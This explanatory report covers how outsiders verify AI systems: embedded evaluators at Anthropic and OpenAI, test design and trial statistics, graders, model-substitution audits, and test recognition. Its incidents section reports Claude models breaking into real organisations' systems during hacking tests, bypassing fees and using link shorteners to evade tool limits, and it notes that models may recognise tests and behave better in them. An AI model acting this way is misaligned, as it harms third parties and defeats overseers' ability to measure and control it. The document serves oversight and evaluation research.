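On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so. Under the pledge, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), the evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the finished models and how the company trains them. According to Krywko, they would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, and would have the right to publish. Anthropic could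 redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access the same day. Ten days later OpenAI said that outsiders could assess its models during training, but it named no partners and set no terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). It also published principles for assessors, including one that gives the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

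Anthropic acted first, giving six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools in October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions. But although METR stated its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

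OpenAI's programme began on 16 November with four organisations, and it is narrower than Altman's promise.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, and limits on using what employees tell them |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
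| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, including results on internal models that the public will not see.

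Apollo has accepted an unusual restriction. It cannot publish what OpenAI employees say in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ignored a warning, and no document recorded this, OpenAI could keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the freedom to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

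Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors really seemed free to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

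Both companies still fall short of the standard in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The paper recommends that evaluators combine access to internal systems, staff and documents. It also recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. A six-week pilot is a reasonable way to find problems with laptops and permissions, but it can't show how a company behaves when a release is late and a test has just failed.

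Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. SE Gyges objects that a bank supervisor has legal authority, whereas Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The objection applies equally to OpenAI's assessors. If Congress made embedded evaluators compulsory, as Amodei has since proposed, a developer could no longer end an investigation by revoking the evaluators' access.

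## Designing tests and deciding how many are enough

A verifier with good access still has to decide what to test and how many times. Suppose a pharmacy chain has a chatbot that tells customers whether two medicines are safe to take together. The developer claims it calls a dangerous combination safe in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. A verifier could ask it ten questions or a hundred thousand, and the choice of questions could make the chatbot look much better or worse than it is.

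### Drawing cases from ordinary use

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), advises outside evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring before they choose a test. For the chatbot, this means defining the population (every use the claim covers) as all conversations between customers and the current version, including those in which a customer misspells a medicine or changes the subject halfway.

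The verifier can take the past three months of conversations from the pharmacy's log, remove the names, and sample at random. If only 1 conversation in 200 concerns warfarin, a blood thinner that interacts badly with many medicines, a sample of 2,000 will contain only about ten warfarin conversations. The verifier can draw 500 more and avoid distorting the overall rate by giving all the warfarin conversations together their true weight of 0.5%.

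The log contains nothing about a medicine that goes on sale next month, and a chatbot that has not launched has no log. The verifier might then use questions that customers asked pharmacists by phone, although people may phrase their questions differently when they write to a chatbot.

Long conversations are hard to replay, because a customer's third message may make no sense if the system answers the second one differently. Testers therefore often have another language model play the customer. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by the Singaporean and South Korean AI safety institutes that used this method. In one run, an agent could not find the details of a flight it had tried to book, and the simulated customer invented a confirmation number and departure times, which the agent then used. Giving the simulated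 customer more background information mostly solved the problem.

### Random samples and adversarial search

In a random sample, the verifier knows each conversation's chance of selection. The verifier can therefore use the share of failures in the sample to estimate the share across all customers' conversations, and can calculate how far off that estimate is likely to be.

Very rare failures need another method. If one conversation in a million goes wrong, a random sample of 30,000 has only about a 3% chance of containing a failure. A skilled tester might find one in an afternoon through adversarial search, for example by trying foreign brand names, noticing that one confuses the chatbot, and trying more like it. Adversarial search matters most where users may be malicious, because someone who finds a failure can repeat it at will.

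Testers cannot use a search to estimate how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use, because they choose each question in light of the previous answers. If 40 of 500 attempts succeed, the 8% success rate depends on the tester's skill as well as the chatbot's weaknesses, and it is little help in predicting how often ordinary customers will see a failure. The same is true of the 2.8% success rate in Gray Swan's competition. A search that finds no failures doesn't show that they are rare either, since a better tester might have found one.

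Verifiers need both methods. Steinhardt, of Transluce, told Krywko that sampling random interactions "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". But once a search reveals the problem with foreign brand names, the verifier can count how often those names appear in the log and estimate how many customers are at risk.

### Rules to settle before the first run

The verifier should write the grading rule before seeing any answers. It has to decide, for example, whether "probably fine, but ask your doctor" counts as calling a dangerous combination safe, and what to do with a conversation that crashes. Baek and colleagues made their criteria as factual as possible, asking whether an email disclosed any API keys (passwords for programs) instead of whether it disclosed "sensitive information". They also marked a safety criterion "not applicable" if the agent never reached the risky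 step. An agent that fails to send an email can't leak anything in it, and counting this as safe behaviour would give less capable agents better safety scores.

Testers usually need trial and error to find prompts and settings that suit the model. If they use the same questions for this and for the final result, the score may not generalise to new questions. The Network considers reusing questions in this way one of the most common and serious mistakes. It suggests exploring with two to five questions, adjusting the settings on 70–80% of the rest, and saving 20–30% for the final result. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb. They would be wasteful for the pharmacy chatbot, which needs only a few hundred questions for adjustments but tens of thousands for the final test.

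The final questions should also stay secret, as Gray Swan's do, so that developers cannot train on them and agents with internet access cannot look up the answers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme in which NIST, the US standards institute, tests models on previously unseen data. Once the developer has seen the failed cases, those questions are no longer secret, and a retest needs new ones. If the developer corrects those 12 answers and the verifier repeats the questions, the chatbot will seem to have improved more than it has.

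The verifier must also allow for a model that answers the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on another. The Network warns that answers vary, partly because of how providers batch requests, even at temperature zero, a setting that should make a model always choose the most likely next word. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which national AI institutes had two models attempt 79 hacking exercises ten times each. One model had both successes and failures on 57% of the exercises and the other on 49%, so much of the result would have depended on chance if each exercise had been run only once.

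How a verifier should count repeated runs depends on the claim being tested. An agent that solves an exercise in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. For hacking, the 89% figure matters more, because an attacker can keep trying. A pharmacy customer usually asks once, so there the verifier should use the average success rate per attempt.

### How many failure-free trials support a rate

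Let p be the chatbot's true failure rate, and suppose that the trials are independent. The chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 10,000, a verifier who tests 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of seeing no failures, so a clean result would mean very little. The verifier needs a test so long that a chatbot this bad would rarely get through it without a failure. By convention, "rarely" means 5% of the time:

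(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.0001, this is −2.9957 divided by −0.000100005, or 29,956 trials after rounding up. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives a quick approximation of 30,000.

Here, 95% confidence means that a chatbot that fails in at least 1 in 10,000 conversations would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular chatbot has a 95% chance of failing less often than that.

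A test that allows no failures can reject good systems. A chatbot that fails once in 100,000 conversations is ten times better than the claim requires, but it has about a 26% chance of failing the test. If the verifier allows one failure, it needs about 47,400 trials, and this chatbot then passes about 92% of the time. The verifier has to choose between the two tests in advance. If it starts with 29,956 trials and extends the test to 47,400 whenever it sees exactly one failure, the chance of passing a chatbot that fails once in 10,000 conversations rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

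After a clean test, the verifier can say that it drew 29,956 conversations at random from three months of the log and found no dangerous answer under its published grading rule. It can also say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate for this version in similar conversations is below 1 in 10,000. It cannot say that the chatbot never gives dangerous answers, that it would withstand someone trying to trick it, or that the next version will be as good. The verifier should also state how many failures the rate would mean in practice. At a million uses a day, 1 in 10,000 means 100 failures daily.

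Trials on this scale are affordable for short conversations but not for long tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's simulated network cost $168, so 29,956 such runs would cost about $5 million. Verifiers of agents that work for hours will mostly have to make much weaker claims about rates.

### What the assumptions cost

The calculation assumes independent trials and a perfect grader. A chatbot that gets one wording of a question wrong will probably get some of the others wrong too, so ten wordings provide less information than ten separate questions. Writing 3,000 questions and having a language model reword each of them ten ways therefore saves work but yields less information than writing the same number of separate questions.

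Statisticians estimate this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the verifier needs 3.7 times as many trials, or about 110,800, spread over some 11,080 scenarios. This figure is approximate, and the correlation is hard to know. If no trial fails, the results contain no evidence about whether failures cluster, so the verifier has to take the correlation from an earlier test or guess it. Using 29,956 separate conversations is usually simpler.

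A grader that misses some failures also increases the number of trials needed. If it catches 90% of failures, a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 shows up as 0.9 in 10,000, so the verifier needs about 33,300 trials to rule it out.

| Assumption | Trials needed to support a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Independent trials, perfect grader, no failures | 29,956 |
| The same, with one failure allowed | About 47,400 |
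| No failures, grader catches 90% | About 33,300 |
| No failures, ten variants per scenario, correlation 0.3 | About 110,800 |
| Both of the last two problems together | About 123,200 |

A model's score on a standard benchmark of 500 fixed science questions measures its performance on those questions and can only estimate its performance on science questions in general. According to the blog Future Ethics, NIST criticises evaluators in a report for confusing the two and for often calculating margins of error with methods that don't match the figure they publish. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces the report, in which NIST used simulations and the results of 22 models on three benchmarks to show that explicit statistical models can estimate the general score correctly and show how much of the variation comes from differences in the questions' difficulty.

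### A ratio between two groups

Legal tests often compare two rates. Suppose a hiring tool selects 120 of 300 men and 30 of 100 women. The rates are 40% and 30%, and their ratio is 0.75, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

To find the uncertainty, a statistician usually works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error here is

√(1/30 − 1/100 + 1/120 − 1/300) ≈ 0.168

The logarithm of 0.75 is −0.288. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, then converting back, gives a 95% interval of about 0.54 to 1.04. The data are therefore compatible with a tool that selects women at about half the rate of men and with one that selects both at the same rate.

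The verifier can say that the tool selected women at 0.75 times the rate of men among these 400 applicants. That figure is exact. The verifier can also say that the sample is too small to show whether the difference would persist among future applicants. It cannot say that it "found no bias", because the interval includes severe bias as well as equality. It also cannot say that the tool is illegal.

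Data on ten times as many applicants might help less than a client expects. If the rates stayed the same, the interval would shrink to about 0.68 to 0.83. The verifier could then rule out equal treatment but still could not tell whether the long-run ratio was above or below 0.8.

### Automated graders

Few verifiers can pay pharmacists to read 30,000 conversations, so they use language models as graders. In the international exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, two graders judged whether agents had handled tasks involving fraud or sensitive information safely. Each language had 156 tasks. Depending on the language, one grader disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of them, and the other on 23% to 41%. The graders were usually more lenient than the humans, though both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. In one case, a grader noted that an agent had started a harmful task but still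 classified the result as an "outright refusal".

Baek and colleagues got much better results. Humans checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the automated grader on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in South Korea's. The specific yes-or-no criteria probably explain much of the improvement, but the graders and tasks also differed from those in the earlier exercise. Agreement on individual criteria can also make the grader look more reliable than it is, because a single disputed criterion can change the verdict on a run. In Singapore, the humans and the grader agreed completely on only 91.7% of the checked runs.

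A grader can also agree with humans often and still miss failures. The agents met at least 80% of the applicable safety criteria in every set of results, so a grader that approved everything would still have agreed with the humans most of the time. The pharmacy's verifier needs to know what share of dangerous answers its grader misses. Rereading a sample of approved answers would hardly help, because if 1 in 10,000 is dangerous, a sample of 500 will almost certainly contain none.

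A better method is to have pharmacists write 29 dangerous answers and mix them in with the real ones. If the grader catches all 29, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that the grader catches at least 90% of answers like these, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. The pharmacists should include subtle mistakes, or the test will overstate how well the grader catches dangerous answers.

False alarms are easier to deal with. A grader that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 good answers will flag about 30 in the whole test, few enough for a pharmacist to check by hand.

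### When two laboratories run the same test

Two competent laboratories can get different results from the same system. NIST describes an early joint exercise in which members of the Network ran tests on two software platforms and discussed how differences in method affected the results. Baek and colleagues made a much more direct comparison. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes used the same 12 tasks, three models, grader and criteria, and ran each task ten times per model, but each built its own testing software.

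On the six tasks that Singapore designed, the best model was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of Singapore's runs and 35.0% of South Korea's. Each figure comes from 60 runs, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. If a certificate had required a score of 50%, the model would have passed in Singapore and failed in South Korea.

This was the worst of the six comparisons of this kind. In the other five, the institutes' figures were within five percentage points of each other. But similar totals can hide differences. On the South Korean tasks, one model met 89.7% of the correctness criteria in Singapore's runs and 74.2% in South Korea's, and the two institutes disagreed about which model was the most correct. Singapore also excluded 17 of its 180 runs on these tasks because they hit a length limit, while South Korea had none to exclude.

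A confidence interval does not account for this kind of disagreement. If Singapore's runs are treated as independent, its 58.3% has a 95% interval of about 46% to 71%, and South Korea's result is well outside it. A laboratory's statistics can't reveal an error in its own setup, however many trials it runs, so when much depends on a result, a second laboratory should repeat at least part of the test with its own software, and the verifier should publish both figures.

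### Tests that affected real organisations

An agent under test can harm people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. None of the organisations had noticed, according to Fortune (2026). One model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised a company's application, then concluded that the company was not part of the exercise and stopped.

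Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the tests' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error connected the models to the open internet. The company first found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found a fourth only in August, after discovering more transcripts with internet access while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. Anthropic might never have found the fourth incident if it had not been preparing for outside scrutiny.

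AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in the test that led to the British incident reported in August. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in such tests. A small trial first would not have made the full test safe, because even 43 runs without such actions would have supported only the conclusion that the failure rate was below about 7%.

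Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less serious behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed token or fee requirements for accessing data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the White House responded to the disclosure by directing AI companies to secure their systems.

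Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, so outsiders cannot easily check this.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Other verifiers should also keep agents offline unless a test needs a connection. Telling a model that it is offline doesn't block its access, so before each batch of runs, verifiers should confirm that the test environment is offline by trying to reach an outside address from inside it.

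Imitation services can replace many real ones. Baek and colleagues ran local copies of databases, file stores and other tools, which also let them set dates to suit each task. They still used a live Slack workspace because Slack was hard to imitate. However, a crude imitation may reveal to the model that it is in a test.

If a test needs the internet, somebody has to be able to stop it while it is running. Anthropic now uses an automatic classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Being able to stop a test is especially important when the sample is large. If an agent does something harmful to outsiders in 1 run in 1,000, a test of 30,000 live runs would cause about 30 incidents.

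Responsibilities can easily go unassigned when two organisations share the work of testing. One outside partner built all the tests in which Claude broke into real systems, while Anthropic supplied the models with their cyber safeguards off. A contract for such tests should specify who checks the network settings before each run, who watches the agent, and how quickly they must warn anyone it harms.

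## Checking that tested behaviour matches behaviour in use

A verifier can state a failure rate for the version of the pharmacy chatbot it tested, but the version customers use may behave differently. The company hosting it may be running another model, or the same model with different instructions or a filter switched off. The developer may have changed the system since the test. The model may also have detected the test and behaved better than usual. A check for one of these problems can easily miss the others.

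### When another model answers

Many companies that offer chatbots send each question to a hosting provider, which runs the model and charges for the text it returns. The provider can save money by substituting a smaller model, or by compressing the right one, storing each weight less precisely.

An auditor cannot detect a substituted model from one answer, because even the genuine model's answers vary. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare collections of answers. The auditor runs the genuine model and collects, for example, ten answers to each of 25 prompts, then collects the same number from the provider. The auditor then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts how often they have the same character in the same position. If both collections came from the same model, the provider's answers should match the genuine answers about as closely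 as the genuine answers match each other. To see how large a difference chance could produce, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two collections many times and recalculate the difference each time.

In simulations, this test detected compressed or otherwise altered models in a median of 77.4% of trials. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints (each is one model offered by one provider) at nine companies selling access to Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some by as much as a different model would. Each audit cost less than $1. A difference does not prove dishonesty, since it may come from a software bug, but only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would alter the output. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

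*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that the test did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from a compressed model. The researchers also trained classifiers to tell compressed models from the originals, but these were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Looking for identical answers does not work either, because even at settings meant to remove randomness, the providers' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models.

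TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for partial substitution. The auditor calculates how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. An honest provider's settings, such as a penalty for repeating words, tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor first adjusts for any shift across the whole batch. The auditor then counts the answers that still look very surprising and compares that count with the number an honest provider's settings would normally produce.

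An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 plus a few minutes of computing. The test wrongly flagged endpoints that served the claimed model at most 6.9% of the time. When a tenth of the answers came from a substitute model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, whereas two older tests never did under comparable conditions. It did much worse when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and in one such setting it never detected the substitution. This is a serious weakness for a verifier, because leaving an old release running under a new certificate is a common mistake.

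Both tests compare the provider with a genuine copy of the model, which outsiders can get only if the developer has published the weights. For other models, they can compare the provider with the developer's own service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Real Money, Fake Models* for unofficial resellers of models from companies such as OpenAI and Google. They found 17 such services, used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. Eleven endpoints failed an identity check based on each model's characteristic answers. Zhang and colleagues caution that this check can support a claim that a reseller substituted another model, but not prove it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on medical exam questions through Google and about 37% through the resellers. A hospital whose chatbot ran on one of these services could not rely on a test of Gemini done through Google's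 own service.

### Tying a result to particular weights

A cooperative developer can offer stronger evidence than the system's outputs, the simplest kind being a cryptographic commitment. Before the test, the developer runs the file of weights through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Changing a single weight would produce a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly construct another file that produces the same one. The verifier hashes the weights it tests and puts the string in its report. An inspector can later hash the weights on the developer's server and compare the result with the string in the report.

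If the strings match, the server holds the tested file. The match does not show that this file produced any particular customer's answer.

A secure enclave, the sealed part of a computer that AVERI used to protect its test questions, can close that gap. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a working prototype, described in *Attestable Audits* (2025).

1. The enclave starts from published software, and the chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies this software.
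2. The developer and the verifier check the attestation. The developer then sends its weights in encrypted form, and the verifier sends its test the same way, so neither sees the other's secrets.
3. The enclave hashes the weights and the test, runs the test, and publishes a signed record that links both hashes to the result.
4. When customers use the model, another enclave loads the weights and stops if their hash differs from the one in the record.
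5. Each customer receives a signed statement with the answer, linking it to the question, the model and the test result.

This also catches honest mistakes, such as installing the wrong version. The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU). But Cai and colleagues found that a newer GPU's built-in enclave reduced output by only about 15% for a single request and by less than 3% for 64 simultaneous requests. Cost is therefore no longer a good reason to refuse, at least for models that fit on one GPU.

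Everyone still has to trust the company that made the chip, and researchers have found ways to attack enclaves. The prototype also had too little memory for the full model, so Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version. It scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9% for the full model. An attestation can prove that the compressed version was made from the full model, but not that the two behave alike.

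A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chip. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights. After the model answers a question, the developer's software expresses the whole calculation as a very large set of equations that hold only if the committed weights give that answer to that question. The software then produces a short proof that the equations hold. The proof has to satisfy random challenges that a false calculation would almost certainly fail. The verifier can check the proof quickly without learning anything about the weights.

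These proofs used to be very slow. In 2022, one took 41 minutes for a single prediction by a small image model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an early system for language models, needs 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters (its individual weights) and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token on a model with 32 billion parameters, which works out to about 15 to 24 seconds for 1,000 tokens, compared with 16 minutes at zkLLM's rate. Part of the gain comes from a faster GPU, and Sable does not yet keep the weights secret. Slower set-ups remain common. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens took 104 seconds on ordinary processors with the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model.

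Preparing a model for such proofs takes time and storage. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), committing to the weights took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, so a model with 70 billion would need roughly two and a half hours if the trend continued. The system in *FlashProve-Next* (2026) stores about 32 bytes per parameter, or 2.2 terabytes for a model of that size.

Methods that need less computation also check less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes that the provider commit to every intermediate value in a calculation and reveal only a small sample, which a customer can check in 12 milliseconds. This gives the customer a good chance of detecting a false calculation, rather than near-certainty. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes another lightweight scheme, which adds about 1% to the running time of a model with 13 billion parameters.

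| Method | What it ties to the weights | Measured cost | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published hash | The test report | Very small | Which model answered a given customer |
| Secure enclave | The test result and every answer from the enclave | About 3% to 15% of output on one GPU | That the chip is sound and its maker honest |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Each answer that comes with a proof | Seconds to minutes per answer | Anything about answers without a proof |

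A verifier can ask for proofs of a random sample of answers rather than all of them. If a provider substituted 5% of its answers, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one substituted answer. For this to work, the provider would have to record all its answers before learning which ones the verifier had picked.

None of these methods shows that the model is safe. They also don't cover the model's instructions, its filters or the documents it looks up, unless the developer commits to those as well.

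### The same model with other settings

Changing a chatbot's instructions can alter its behaviour a great deal, and a hash of the model's weights would not detect the change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions reached users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

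Differences between versions of a product can also make a test result hard to interpret. In October 2026 the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on practical questions about voting, as NPR reported the next month in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Overall, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the interface for software developers. The non-profit said it had got similar results on the website.

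The same dispute had arisen in 2024. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Meta and Google expected their public chatbots to reflect their work on voter information better than the developer interface did. Anthropic said at the time that its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first.

If the results on the website really were comparable, Anthropic's objection explains little. Even if the objection is right, the errors matter to anyone who uses another company's app built on the developer interface. But the objection is fair for any test that mixes interfaces, and a verifier can settle it in advance by putting the same questions to both. Suppose it uses 300 questions. Only those answered correctly on one interface and wrongly on the other reveal a difference. If the interfaces were equally error-prone, a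 split as uneven as 30 questions wrong only on the developer interface and 12 wrong only on the website would occur less than 1% of the time. The verifier could then report a separate error rate for each interface.

Some versions of an AI system are easy to overlook because the public never sees them. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in the safeguards on exchanges with Anthropic's contractors.

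Before testing, the verifier should list every route by which people reach the model, including those for staff and contractors. For each route it tests, it should record the instructions, filters, connected tools, sources the model can search, and settings such as temperature. A deployer can then compare this record with its own configuration. For example, an employer that has changed its hiring tool's cut-off score would see that the published selection rates do not apply to its version of the tool.

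### When the system changes after the test

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. A change is substantial if it happens after the system goes on sale or into use, the developer did not plan for it in the original assessment, and it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. The requirement applies even if only the existing deployer uses the system.

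Suppose the developer of the nursing tool had planned in its assessment to retrain it every month on new applications and to keep the error rate below 1%. Monthly retraining within that plan would not be a substantial modification. Replacing the underlying model with another company's probably would be, if that affected compliance, and so would using the tool to screen surgeons. The definition sensibly spares developers a new assessment for every small update, but it also gives them a reason to describe future changes as broadly as possible. The developer of a hiring tool also makes the first judgement about whether a change is substantial, whereas the notified body that certified a biometric system has to approve any change that could affect its compliance.

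A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the developer's legal duties for it. The European Union's 2026 amendment entitles the newly responsible company to help from the original developer, including adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original developer owes none of this if it clearly stated that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital that builds a hiring tool on a general chatbot despite such a statement would have to prove compliance without the original developer's help.

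Outside these rules, a contract or certificate can specify in advance which changes require which tests. A reasonable list might look like this.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | The whole test, with new questions |
| New instructions or filters | Tests of the behaviour they are meant to control, and a sample of ordinary cases |
| New tool, such as web browsing | Tests of what the system does with it, since the old test had none |
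| New group of users | A random sample of their conversations |
| Compression or new hardware | A statistical comparison with the tested version, then the full test if they differ |
| Serious incident | Tests based on the incident |

Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour for frontier developers. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, at regular intervals, with extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents. Automated monitoring would cover what changes fastest, including how the model answers requests and how the developer has configured it.

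Monitoring for changes is cheap. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each provider reported for the first token of the reply. Checking one endpoint this way for a year would cost about $0.14. The probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over successive groups of 24 readings and counted only large, unusual jumps. They found 37 suspected changes. They also asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not answer, and two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

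Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, report token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using only the text it returns. The method uses prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to begin its reply in two different ways, so that even a small change to the model makes one beginning dominate. Hourly checks cost about $0.52 per endpoint a year. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints and found changes at eight. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

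Neither method shows whether a change matters. New hardware may cause an alarm even if the system behaves the same, while a change to the documents a chatbot looks up may alter its behaviour without causing one. An alarm is therefore a reason to repeat part of the test.

Chauvin and colleagues found an average of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes occurred at random at that rate, an endpoint would have about a 42% chance of going one year without a change and a 3% chance of going four years. Providers differed widely, and the researchers found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. A certified developer may also be more careful than a company selling cheap access. Still, these figures suggest that one year is a long time to rely on a New York bias audit of a tool built on a language model, and that the four years allowed for the AI Act's certificates for biometric systems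 is longer still. An expiry date limits how long an unnoticed change can mislead people, but detecting the change would protect them better.

Monitoring should also cover results. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform in use. For the nursing tool, recruiters could recheck 200 randomly chosen rejections each month. If 12 of the rejected applicants had valid licences when the test results implied only two would, there would be a problem, whatever its cause.

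### When the system recognises the test

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2% of conversations, but recognises 90% of tests and passes all of those. Only the remaining 10% can reveal the fault, so in 1,000 tests the verifier finds about two failures instead of 20, a rate of 0.2%. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 0.2%.

A verifier who knew the recognition rate could correct the result by dividing it by the share of tests that the chatbot did not recognise. Here, 0.2% divided by 0.1 gives the true 2%. But small errors in the estimated recognition rate change the corrected result considerably. An estimate of 80% would give a true rate of 1%, and an estimate of 95% would give 4%. The correction also assumes that the unrecognised tests resemble ordinary use, which may be false if the most dangerous questions are also the most obviously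 artificial.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of humans scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. The models tested are now old, and there is little reason to expect newer ones to be worse at recognising tests.

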